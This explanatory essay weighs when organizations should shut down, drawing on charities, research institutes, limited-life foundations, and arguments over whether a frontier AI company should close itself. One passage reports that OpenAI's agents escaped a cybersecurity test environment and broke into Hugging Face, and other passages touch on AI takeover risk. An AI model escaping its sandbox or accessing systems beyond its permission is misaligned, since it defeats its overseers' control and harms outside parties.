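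Some supporters thought this was too soon. The blog post *Dear Evan Wolfson* (2015) urged him to keep the group going because so much remained to be done. *Reason* described a sociologist's more specific worry: after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, some resistant places took years to comply. This was a fair point, but other gay-rights groups could deal with resistance and were eager to employ Freedom to Marry's people. The case for staying open would have been much stronger if no other group could have dealt with resistance.

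The March of Dimes, then called the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, made the opposite choice. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how its president, Basil O'Connor, realized in 1951 that a polio vaccine would make the foundation obsolete. He put Melvin Glasser "in charge of worrying" about its future. Gallup surveyed 2,000 people, and researchers from Columbia University interviewed 1,000 members of the public and 234 leaders of local chapters. They concluded that if the foundation kept its volunteers and chapters, it could probably take on other health problems.

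David Sills, one of the Columbia researchers, studied those volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), which examined what happens to an organization when its job is done. He called the adoption of a new aim a "succession of goals" and thought the foundation was well placed for it. Dron (2025) notes in *Defining preventable birth defects* that the foundation's leaders had commissioned this research. They had mainly asked whether their supporters would follow them to a new cause, not whether that cause needed them.

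Glasser did look for needs that other agencies neglected, and found 16. But the new cause also had to suit a charity that depended on small gifts from millions of people. O'Connor doubted that the problems of old age would interest the chapters, and the planners expected that stigma would make it hard to raise money for research on mental illness. Glasser wrote that donors gave partly out of "fantasy hope", so the cause had to be a problem that science might someday solve. The health campaigner Mary Lasker, in an oral history at Columbia University, called it a great shame that O'Connor had passed over mental health, which he had reportedly described as the country's greatest single problem.

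In 1958 the foundation announced a broad program covering arthritis, birth defects and polio. It had already tried to merge with an arthritis charity, but the charity's chapters refused, although its national officials agreed. Donations fell for ten years after the vaccine. By 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for polio care, and in 1960 O'Connor stopped paying for it. In 1964 he handed the arthritis program over to a reorganized Arthritis Foundation. Donations rose again in 1965, after the foundation had narrowed its work to birth defects, but they did not return to their 1954 peak of more than $64 million until the 1980s.

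The March of Dimes went on to campaign for newborn screening, rubella vaccination, and folic acid, a vitamin that prevents some serious birth defects. Its survival did a lot of good, but that does not prove the choice to continue was right, because the same donors and volunteers might have done as much good through other charities.

A change of work can go more smoothly. *Nonprofit Version 2.0* (Rakesh, 2020) summarizes a six-year study by Cannon and Kreutzer of two Irish peace-building charities that lost support after the Northern Ireland peace process succeeded. One brought in consultants and a new chief executive, shed old members and rejected its founding ideas, and it shrank. The other worked out a new purpose with its members and stayed about the same size. Two charities are too few to establish a rule, and the study measured survival, not usefulness.

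Nonprofits may close after succeeding more often than the famous example of the March of Dimes suggests. Rakesh cites a 2007 study that found that Spanish nonprofit associations closed mainly because they had completed their missions.

AI organizations can learn only so much from Freedom to Marry and the March of Dimes, because neither was trying to stop doing harm. The March of Dimes could keep its leaders, chapters and fundraising because nothing was wrong with them. If a board suspects its own leaders or funders of causing harm, changing only the organization's work would leave the suspected cause in place. Before choosing new work, directors could ask whether anyone would found their organization today to do it. If not, they are probably choosing the work to keep the organization going.

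### What closing destroys

Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) observed that a charity that closes after meeting its goal gives up infrastructure that could serve other needs. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research group that helped establish AI safety as a field, is a good case for estimating that loss. However, the university closed it on April 16, 2024, so the institute did not dissolve itself, and most accounts of the closure come from its former staff.

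The team was the most valuable thing the Future of Humanity Institute lost when it closed. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Many of them continued the same work elsewhere, but no longer as a group. Toby Ord went on to study AI governance at another Oxford school, Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company trying to build safe AI, and Anders Sandberg joined a new research center. One member told Sandberg that nobody could recreate the institute by copying its structure, because it had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture.

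Ough adds in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that some alumni now work at the leading commercial AI laboratories. A board that plans to close its organization because of capability spillover should first consider where its staff might go. If the hypothetical institute's 20 researchers all joined frontier AI companies, closing it could do more harm than keeping it open.

An organization can move its people more easily than its reputation. The institute's staff discussed leaving Oxford, moving to the physics faculty, or hiring a chief executive to manage the institute while its founder, Nick Bostrom, directed research. They were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, but many of them eventually lost it anyway. The institute's AI governance team, its largest, had left in 2021 to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. It became the Centre for the Governance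 of AI, and Sandberg reports that it has done very well. Moving a team out while it is intact preserves far more than waiting for the whole organization to close.

Records are the easiest thing to save. The Future of Humanity Institute still has a web page that lists its main papers and links to its final report and old versions of its site. But a board worried about harm might not want to save everything. If developers use its organization's tests to train stronger models, keeping those tests in an open archive would let that harm continue.

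A dissolved organization also cannot act in an emergency. The Oxford institute's biosafety team noticed the coronavirus outbreak early in 2020, and its researchers soon had a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day. A new group would have needed months to hire people and raise money. But the institute had already lost much of its ability to respond, four years before it closed. When a donor offered to pay for longer-range global forecasts, the university's procedures made the money too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened.

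For this reason, directors should judge their organization by what it could realistically do now, which may be much less than it did in its best year. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. Sandberg was sad to see the institute go but glad that it "did not live past its time", since organizations can lose their mission and keep using resources that others need.

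### Whether to pause first

A cautious board may prefer a pause to dissolution, which cannot be undone. If the fears of harm turn out to be wrong, a board that paused can resume the work. The less certain the directors are about the harm, the more this flexibility matters.

The value of a pause can be estimated. In the hypothetical institute's earlier figures, continuing is worth either 3.8 points a year or nothing, and closing is worth 2.5. If the directors think the two cases equally likely and have to decide today, they should close. If they could learn which figure is right during a six-month pause, they would be equally likely to continue or close afterward, for an average of 3.15 points a year, which is 0.65 more than closing at once.

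The pause loses 1.25 points because the staff and money would do no good anywhere for half a year. The better decision would take nearly two years to make up for that, or nearly four if the pause had only an even chance of settling the question. So a pause is worthwhile if the directors can name what they expect to learn and the institute's work will still matter several years from now. Because AI changes so fast, the work may well not matter by then.

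Dissolution and a long pause also differ less in reversibility than they seem to, because both scatter the team. Founders can register a new nonprofit fairly easily, but they can't easily reassemble the people. The philosophy faculty in effect imposed a partial pause on the institute when it froze hiring and fundraising. Lead researchers and most of the promising younger ones left, and lifting the freeze afterwards would not have brought them back. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its size of five years earlier, and it never spent a large part of a £13.3 million grant.

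Another objection is that pauses tend to end by default, without the directors answering the question they paused to consider. If the organization keeps paying its staff, they drift back to their old work, since they have little else to do and nobody has to vote to resume. If it stops paying them, they find other jobs, and the organization closes without anyone having decided on or planned it.

The objection is strongest against a pause with no end date, such as AI Safety Support's "indefinite pause". Directors can meet most of it by making closure the default. The institute could keep paying its staff for six months, assign them to investigate the suspected harm, and begin winding down on a fixed date unless a majority of directors votes to resume. Directors who won't accept those terms are probably using the pause to put off a decision.

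### Matching the remedy to the harm

If an organization does harm in more than one way, its directors should choose a remedy that deals with the most serious source of harm, then check which other sources the remedy leaves in place.

| Source of the harm | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One program | Stop that program | The people who chose it |
| Not yet known, but a short inquiry could find it | Pause, with a fixed end date | The cause, until the directors act |
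| The method or subject of the work | Change the work | Leaders, funders and name |
| Poor management, or wasteful competition with a similar group | Merge | The work |
| A host's restrictions | Move the team out | The team's own faults |
| Leaders, or a reputation no longer deserved, where the work is sound | Hand the assets to a successor | The work |
| The organization's existence, name or structure, or leaders who will neither change nor leave | Dissolve | Whatever former staff do next |

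## Whether a frontier AI company should shut itself down

The directors of a frontier AI company could use the same test as a charity's directors, but closing the company could have wider effects. A small institute that dissolves affects the world mainly by stopping its own work, while the closure of a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars would be world news and might change what other companies and governments do. Most of the argument over whether a frontier company should close is about that effect.

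### The case for shutting down

In June 2026 the writer Michael Dickens argued that a frontier AI company, no matter which, should shut down and say why. The company would announce that powerful AI could end the human race, that it did not know how to make the technology safe, and that it did not want to be responsible for building it.

Such warnings are common, but the speaker usually gives up little by making them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sale went ahead, and at the end of November the shares were trading above the offer price. Companies list every conceivable danger in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so investors can easily treat extinction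 as just another item. A company that gave up its whole business because of the danger would be much harder to dismiss, since hardly anyone would do that for a claim they did not believe.

Dickens also expected a closure to take some pressure off rivals. By his count, at least three AI companies had said they might prefer to slow down but that others would then race ahead recklessly. If one of them stopped, the rest would have one fewer competitor and some evidence that restraint is possible. Governments have heard about the danger mostly from people who are still building the technology, and a closure would give them a clear signal to act.

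Whether rivals would slow down in response to one company's exit depends on their incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. If that is right, one company's exit gives the others no reason to stop. But companies that say they would slow down if everyone did are describing an assurance game, in which each player prefers restraint as long as it can trust the others to show it too. In that case an exit could help, but only partly, because it removes one competitor without giving the rest a reason to trust each other.

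Dickens did not think a closure would bring sensible regulation by itself, but he thought the companies' present approach, which he described as racing ahead with a dash of safety research, was even less likely to work. He also saw almost no chance that any company would take his advice. Readers looked for a precedent, such as a tobacco company that had closed once everyone knew smoking was harmful, and found none. The closest example anyone offered was the clothing company Patagonia, which moved nearly all its non-voting shares to a climate nonprofit in 2022 and is still in business.

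### The case against

The obvious objection is that rivals would carry on. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard University studied AI companies whose directors can put a mission ahead of investors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), they argue that if only one or two companies have such directors, others will rush to take whatever profitable opportunities those companies give up.

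Some people who want AI development stopped altogether also doubt that closing one company would help. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that if OpenAI closed, another company or country would destroy the world in its place. It also says that Altman probably couldn't close OpenAI if he tried, because the company and Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. It calls for governments to impose a halt on everyone.

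An earlier forum debate about Anthropic concerned the same point. One participant argued that Anthropic's part in the race made catastrophe sooner and more likely. Another replied that the company was only a middleman. If it disappeared, investors would go on paying researchers to advance AI through other companies, and those companies would lobby harder against regulation. This reply wrongly assumes that researchers are interchangeable. People who left because they feared the technology might refuse to work for a rival. One reader of Dickens's proposal thought this refusal would be the most valuable part of a closure, because so few people are good at the work.

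A company that closes also gives up its influence over the rest of the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this influence a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

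Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) leads its rivals to race too, and that even its own safety practices are badly inadequate. He also argued that a company can set an example from second place. If he is right about that, Anthropic would keep much of its influence after giving up the lead, but probably not after closing.

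Dickens thinks a company would lose little by ending its safety research, because he doubts that such research does much to reduce the risk of AI taking control from people. He also notes that much of this research does not need the newest models. The forum writer CA23 is more generous to Anthropic, granting in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. But CA23 believes Anthropic's real plan is to build the most capable AI it can control and then pause, using its lead over rivals for safety research. On current evidence, CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

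Outsiders might also misread the closure. Several readers of Dickens's proposal expected people to conclude that the company had been losing the race, or losing money, and had found a noble excuse. One imagined a less honest competitor telling investors the next day that AI was now so powerful that a rival had shut down in fear, but that his own company knew how to build it safely. A company could answer the suspicion that it had failed by closing while it was plainly successful, but it could do little about a competitor making that pitch.

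A shutdown might not prompt governments to act either. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that when executives were asking for help to slow down in September 2026, the US Treasury answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Some of Dickens's readers expected the government to demand a closing company's models, chips and research on national security grounds. One thought there was about a 50% chance that it would not, because few officials yet expect AI to become so powerful. If officials did take the models and pass them to a military contractor, development could continue there despite the closure.

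There has been one partial test of how others react when a company stops work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment for a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Within weeks, executives across the industry were discussing a slowdown, and Amodei named the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting one. The break-in probably influenced people far more than the pause did, which suggests a company's closure would be more persuasive if it came with evidence of a specific danger.

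### A break-even rule

The two sides disagree about three quantities. Let p be the chance that shutting down causes a binding slowdown, one that other companies cannot ignore. Let G be the amount of risk such a slowdown would remove, and L the amount of risk the company adds by leaving, whether or not a slowdown follows. Shutting down wins if

p × G > L

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% and a binding slowdown would cut it to 10%. Suppose also that losing the company's safety research and influence would add 1 percentage point. Shutting down would then reduce the risk only if it had more than a 10% chance of causing the slowdown. A short or poorly enforced slowdown might cut the risk by only 2 points, in which case the shutdown would need more than a 50% chance of causing it.

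L grows if the staff join a less careful rival. Suppose the rival would add 4 points of risk if it hired everyone, and proportionally less if it hired fewer. With G still at 10, the figures are:

| Share of staff who join the rival | L, in percentage points | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| 25% | 2 | 20% |
| 50% | 3 | 30% |
| 90% | 4.6 | 46% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a company's directors should find out where the staff would go before they argue about how governments would respond. If L is larger than G, closing is not justified, however likely a slowdown is.

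L can also be negative. Dickens thinks that the company's safety research achieves little and that its presence makes rivals hurry. Someone who agrees may believe that leaving would reduce the risk even if nobody followed, in which case the company should close however small p is. Much of the disagreement over whether closing would "work" is therefore about whether the company is making the world safer now, and its directors can look for evidence on that before they decide.

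### OpenAI in November 2023

The best evidence about where staff would go comes from the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI nearly collapsed. The directors were trying to replace its chief executive, though some people now misremember the episode as a failed attempt to shut the company down.

The nonprofit's board then had six members: Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman (the chair), and three people from outside the company, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The board controlled a for-profit business in which Microsoft owned 49%. At noon on Friday, November 17, the four members other than Altman and Brockman fired Altman on a video call and removed him from the board. They announced that he had not been consistently candid with them and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest.

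Fried and Reiter report that Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. It publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI and privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, other investors and OpenAI's managers also pressed for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, a remark Sutskever later attributed to Toner. In an interview soon afterwards, Toner said an OpenAI lawyer had warned her that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her legal duties unless she resigned at once. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner called this an intimidation tactic and stood by her view of the mission.

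On Sunday, November 19, the four remaining directors told staff that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it with colleagues to lead a new AI research team. The next day, about 700 of the 770 employees signed the letter threatening to follow them. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly said he regretted helping to remove Altman. On November 22 the board gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only member of the six-person board to keep his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

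Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors endangered the investors and achieved the opposite of their aim. Altman stayed, and nearly all the directors who had tried to restrain him left. Murati and Sutskever, whom press reports described as among the more safety-minded leaders, eventually founded competing companies. Fried and Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried in 2021 to stop its ice cream sales in Israel. Its parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the Israeli licensee the right to sell there forever. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that safety seemed to have suffered from the attempt by OpenAI's directors to increase it, but that he was not saying they were bad people or had done the wrong thing.

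This reading depends on what the directors wanted. Toner has said that they fired Altman because they could not trust him, and that they did not want to slow OpenAI's work. In testimony at a 2026 trial, former directors again said that he had misled them. Even on that account they failed, because Altman, whom they could not supervise, returned and most of them lost their seats. Whether they made OpenAI more dangerous is less clear. Murati and Sutskever might have left anyway, and Fried and Reiter say only that the company "may well" have become less safe. But in a 2024 article arguing that AI companies must not govern themselves, Toner and McCauley themselves pointed to the loss of senior safety staff after Altman's return.

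Fried and Reiter blame directors who answered to nobody, but *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a *Harvard Law Review* article, describes directors who had too little real power. It emphasizes the power of Microsoft and of employees nobody could replace, and suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments.

A board that tried to close a frontier AI company against the wishes of its staff could expect a rival to offer them jobs and many of them to be willing to accept. In 2023 a rival made such an offer within two days, and about 90% of the staff were prepared to go. In the table above, the required chance of a binding slowdown rises to 46% if that share of the staff moves. The signers were threatening to leave in order to win back their chief executive, so some might have stayed or gone elsewhere. But people who had just lost their jobs would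 have even more reason to accept. To keep a closure from simply moving the staff to a rival, directors would first need to persuade the senior researchers, and the more people they talk to, the more time investors and rivals have to prepare.

### Staying in until overtaken

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) proposes a plan in which the decision to shut down depends on the company's position in the race. The plan is for a responsible developer, called Magma, whose only goal is to prevent AI, or a small group of people using it, from taking over the world. Clymer considers three ways Magma's work might end. Magma could build AI that does AI research, including safety research, at least as capably and responsibly as its own staff. It could join other leading companies in a pause lasting more than about four months. Or it could slow down alone and let others overtake it, which Clymer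 calls self-destruction.

Clymer ranks these outcomes with a few rules for the period when AI has begun to speed up AI research substantially. If a coordinated pause is plausible, Magma should always choose it. If a pause is not plausible and Magma is among the leaders, it should stay in the race. If Magma is about to be decisively overtaken, it should stop competing and spend much more on safety. Clymer says he holds the last two rules weakly.

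A company among the leaders can keep doing relevant safety research and acquire more computing power for it. It can also still stop later. A company that is falling behind has less time. If it is six months behind a reckless leader whose AI is about to take over the research, it may have only a few months before the leader's systems become too dangerous for anyone to influence. Clymer suggests that it consider halting all work on more capable models, moving the freed staff and chips to safety, and campaigning as hard as it can for governments to intervene. Giving up the race would make the company more credible, because officials might otherwise suspect it of trying to slow the leader so that it could catch up.

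One reader saw a serious problem with this. The reader guessed that if OpenAI, then in the lead, announced that its AI had done something extremely dangerous and that the company was shutting down, there was a 15% chance that the most important companies and governments would listen. If a company that was not in the lead did the same, the reader expected everyone to ignore it. Under Clymer's rules, a company would therefore give up its place when its exit would attract the least attention.

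The break-even rule sets different thresholds for a leading company and a lagging one. Suppose the reader's 15% were the chance of a binding slowdown, which is generous because people can listen without acting. A leader could then justify closing as long as L stayed below 1.5 points, which in the earlier example means no more than one employee in eight joining the less careful rival. For a lagging company, p might be 1%, which would justify closing only if L were below 0.1 points. L may really be that small for a company with old models and little influence, so closing can be right even if everyone ignores it, provided the company does something useful with what it has left. Clymer's case for self-destruction is strongest on those grounds, and any value the closure has as a warning adds to it.

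The advice to leaders also has a weakness. It assumes they can always stop later, but stopping becomes harder as a company grows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Each new contract and public shareholder adds someone with a reason to resist a shutdown. Giving up a larger company would be a more convincing warning, but fewer boards would do it.

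### Spending everything on safety

A company could stop competing without closing. Dickens suggested that it might spend its entire budget on safety research and international coordination until the money ran out. A reader of Clymer's plan thought this was the right way to self-destruct. Unlike in a dissolution, the company would keep its staff, models and computing power, at least for some years. It would also give up trying to stay at the frontier, which distinguishes this option from Clymer's second rule.

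According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, enough to spend $20 billion a year for more than six years. Most of it might not be free to spend, however, because a company that stopped growing would still owe suppliers for the computing power it had ordered. It could use some of that power for safety research and try to resell the rest, but the buyer might well be a rival.

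Some of Dickens's readers suggested a milder version, in which the company would stop training more powerful models but keep selling the ones it had. One thought it could also make those models more reliable and harder to misuse. Sales would bring in money for safety research, though less each year as customers moved to newer models from other companies. The company would also still be tempted to rejoin the race, and improving an existing model can be hard to distinguish from building a more capable one.

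Spending down keeps L low, because the company can go on paying people who might otherwise join a rival. Some would still leave, especially those who most enjoy building powerful models. Spending down probably lowers p as well, since a company that keeps its chips and researchers could start again, and outsiders know it. Suppose closing at once has a 15% chance of causing a binding slowdown and adds 3 points of risk, while spending down has a 10% chance and adds 0.5. With G at 10, closing increases the overall risk by 1.5 points and spending down reduces it by 0.5. The safety research might reduce it further. With figures like these, a company should spend down even though closing would be the stronger warning.

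The option is weakest if the company's own safety research makes AI more capable, as critics said of the training method behind ChatGPT. A sudden increase in that research could then speed up the rivals that read it. The company could reduce this danger by favoring work that helps governments detect and verify what developers are doing, or by keeping some results private.

### What companies say about stopping alone

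AI companies now talk openly about slowing down, but mostly about doing it together. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). According to The AI Daily Brief, they argued that competitive pressure prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. Pachocki has gone a little further, saying he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

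Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director who wanted to stop would have to argue that not developing it had become the responsible course. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. He also found that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

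Amodei had made the same division in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that development must slow. He proposed three steps: evaluators with employee-level access at every frontier company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. He noted that the second would need government support because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult.

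By late November, Anthropic was doing somewhat more on its own. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists the measures, which Amodei called experiments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. The company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, began moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Amodei considers six weeks a long delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

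Critics thought Anthropic's planned slowdown was very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated its effect using the group's model of AI progress. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research would continue, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

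Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not see the measures as a serious sacrifice. That makes the measures less useful as a warning, since Dickens's argument relies on the company visibly giving something up.

Amodei calls halting or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are so great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe safe AI was not possible, "we would stop". The decision therefore depends on what the company's leaders believe, and people who run a business of that size have strong reasons to keep believing that AI can be built safely.

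## What happened at foundations that chose to close

Some foundations, known in philanthropy as limited-life foundations, decide to give away all their money and close while they still have plenty. A foundation funded by an endowment has no customers or shareholders, so far fewer people can stop it from closing than could stop a frontier AI company.

### How common they are and why they close

*A Date Certain* (Loh and Buteau, 2017) estimates that about one in ten of the larger American foundations plan to close, based on surveys published between 2009 and 2013. *Limited Life Foundations* (Ostrower, 2009) counted 70 among 850 foundations with paid staff in 2003, or 8%, and cites a survey from the early 1980s that found 10%. It found no evidence that the practice was growing, though some people believed it was. These figures are all more than ten years old, and some very large funders have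 since decided to close, including the Gates Foundation, which announced in 2025 that it would spend all its money and close by the end of 2045.

Loh and Buteau interviewed the leaders of 11 foundations that planned to close, and most said they expected to achieve more by spending faster. But Ostrower talked to leaders of 29 foundations that had planned to close or were undecided, and was struck by how rarely they connected the decision with their mission. Some donors wanted to enjoy the giving themselves or had no children to take over, and others distrusted what later trustees might do. Among foundations whose donors had died, 91% of those planning to close said that following the donor's wishes was very important, compared with 65% of those planning to last forever. Ostrower's study is probably the better guide to ordinary closures, because some of her foundations wanted to keep their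 plans private, while all of Loh and Buteau's appear by name. Harm done by the foundation itself is not among the main reasons for closing in either study.

### Rosenwald and Olin

Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, set up the Rosenwald Fund in 1917. He later required its trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death, because he thought that permanent endowments made trustees timid and that future generations would pay for their own needs. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline.

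The fund is best known for helping to build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South, nearly all of them by 1932. The schools cost about $28 million, of which the fund gave a little over $4 million. Taxes and local people, many of them poor Black families, supplied the rest. In 2011 the economists Daniel Aaronson and Bhashkar Mazumder compared children with more and less access to the schools and concluded that the program explained a sizable part of the rise in schooling among rural Black Southerners. Few grant programs have such good evidence. But it is evidence for building schools, which a permanent foundation could also have done, though perhaps more slowly.

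John M. Olin, a manufacturer of chemicals and ammunition, believed that the Ford Foundation had turned against the free enterprise that created its wealth. He wanted to keep his own money out of the hands of people who disagreed with him, so he asked his foundation's trustees to spend it within a generation. He died in 1982, and the foundation closed in 2005 after giving away about $370 million. It paid for law and economics programs at leading law schools and was an early supporter of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers from which Republican presidents have since chosen many judges.

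Olin got what he wanted, but whether the country benefited is a political question. A foundation can follow its donor's wishes perfectly and still do things that many people consider harmful. Other conservative foundations supported many of the same groups, so nobody can say how much would have happened without Olin's money.

### The Atlantic Philanthropies

Chuck Feeney, who co-founded the airport retailer Duty Free Shoppers, created the Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982 and soon gave it nearly his whole fortune. *Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2010) describes how the foundation drifted toward closing before anyone had formally decided that it should. In 1999 Feeney suggested to the board that it might last another 20 to 30 years. The directors liked the idea but didn't vote, since they were already giving money away too fast for the foundation to be permanent. When John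 Healy became chief executive in late 2001, he told the directors the figures showed they were spending the foundation down, and asked whether they intended to.

In 2002 the Atlantic Philanthropies decided to commit its entire endowment, then nearly $4 billion, by the end of 2016 and to close by 2020. It met both deadlines. It made more than $8 billion in grants in nine countries and territories over its lifetime, according to Lurie's *Operating for Limited Life*. Its president, Christopher Oechsli, credits Atlantic with helping to bring HIV medicine to millions of South Africans and to end the death penalty for juveniles in the United States. Many others worked on both, and Atlantic has not estimated how much of the progress would have happened without its grants.

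Feeney wanted to see results in his lifetime, and the trustees worried that later leaders would distort the mission and that permanent foundations become slow and preoccupied with their own image. They also wanted to make bigger grants than a permanent foundation could afford, since most spend only about 5% of their endowment a year.

The decision to close made Atlantic larger for a time. Its staff had peaked at 82 before 2002, but reached 124 between 2007 and 2011 and 105 in the last phase. Other foundations have also grown after choosing to close. The S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation in San Francisco went from 9 employees to 40 because it had to give away much more each year. Growing before closing makes sense for a foundation that believes in its work, but a board that suspects its organization of doing harm should not copy this approach, because the organization would do more of that work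 for years before it stopped.

### Lankelly Chase

Lankelly Chase, a British foundation that supported work on poverty and social injustice, is a much closer example of closing because of harm. It held £144 million in March 2022, according to Civil Society's *60-year-old foundation to close and redistribute over £100m in assets* (2023). In July 2023 it announced that it would give away all its assets and close within five years. It described traditional philanthropy as so entangled with "Colonial Capitalism" that it inevitably continues the harms of the past. Its chief executive, Julian Corner, said in The National's *UK charity foundation to abolish itself and give away 130m* (2023) that philanthropy is a product of that system but presents itself as the cure.

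The LankellyChase Foundation's trustees had two main objections to its form. Its income came from investments in an economy that they blamed for much of the suffering they were trying to relieve. It also held power over the groups it funded, because it decided who got money. The trustees had tried to share that power, but they wrote in the foundation's *Annual report and financial statements for the year ended 31 March 2025* (2025) that this hadn't been possible while their own decisions remained at the center.

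In *Lankelly Chase and the future of charitable foundations*, Purkis (2025) found this reasoning weak. He argued that anyone with a pension invests in the same economy, and that closing one foundation will make almost no difference to it. He also argued that money cannot simply "flow freely" to communities, as Lankelly Chase hoped, because someone still has to decide who receives it. He thought Lankelly Chase's most promising grants since the announcement were ones that any flexible foundation could make without closing.

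In terms of the test for continuing or closing, Purkis believes that nearly all of the harm would happen even if the foundation closed. He is persuasive about the investments, since other people will buy whatever shares the foundation sells. His reply about power is less complete. Someone must choose who gets the money, but it matters who that is, and a closed foundation no longer chooses. Lankelly Chase has not published any measurement of the harm it believes it was doing, so outsiders cannot check whether closing will reduce it.

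The foundation has found it hard to give the money away. The figures below come from its accounts and from Civil Society's *Funder publishes plans for final £5m of grants ahead of closure* (2026).

| Year ending in March | Total spending | Funds left |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £15.7 million | £116.0 million |
| 2025 | £9.1 million | £106.9 million |
| 2026 | £17.7 million | £94 million |

A spokesperson said the foundation still plans to distribute everything by March 2028. To do so, it would have to spend about £47 million a year from March 2026, more than two and a half times its highest annual spending since the announcement.

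Lankelly Chase's trustees budgeted £25.6 million for the year to March 2025 but spent only about £9 million. They blamed delays in setting up a new structure for distributing the money, and uncertainty over when they could release funds to the Baobab Foundation, which supports Black and other minority community groups. Lankelly Chase promised Baobab £8 million in 2023, and said then that the ease of that decision had helped it make the bolder decision to close.

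By December 2025 the foundation had ended its old programs, granting nearly £20 million more to close them responsibly, and was still researching how communities might control the rest of its money. The trustees argued that truly different approaches could not emerge while the old model was in place. They may be right, but they dismantled a working grant-maker before they knew what would replace it, while most of its money was still unspent.

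### What evaluators learned from the closures

Foundations that were closing paid for most of the research on foundation closures. Atlantic funded Ostrower's and Proscio's studies and published Lurie's, while the Bechtel foundation funded Loh and Buteau's. The researchers report many problems, so the funding doesn't seem to have silenced them. But no one has compared the achievements of closing foundations with those of similar permanent ones. Ostrower came closest by asking both kinds to rate themselves. A third of the foundations planning to close rated themselves excellent at using their resources for greater impact, compared with 23% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

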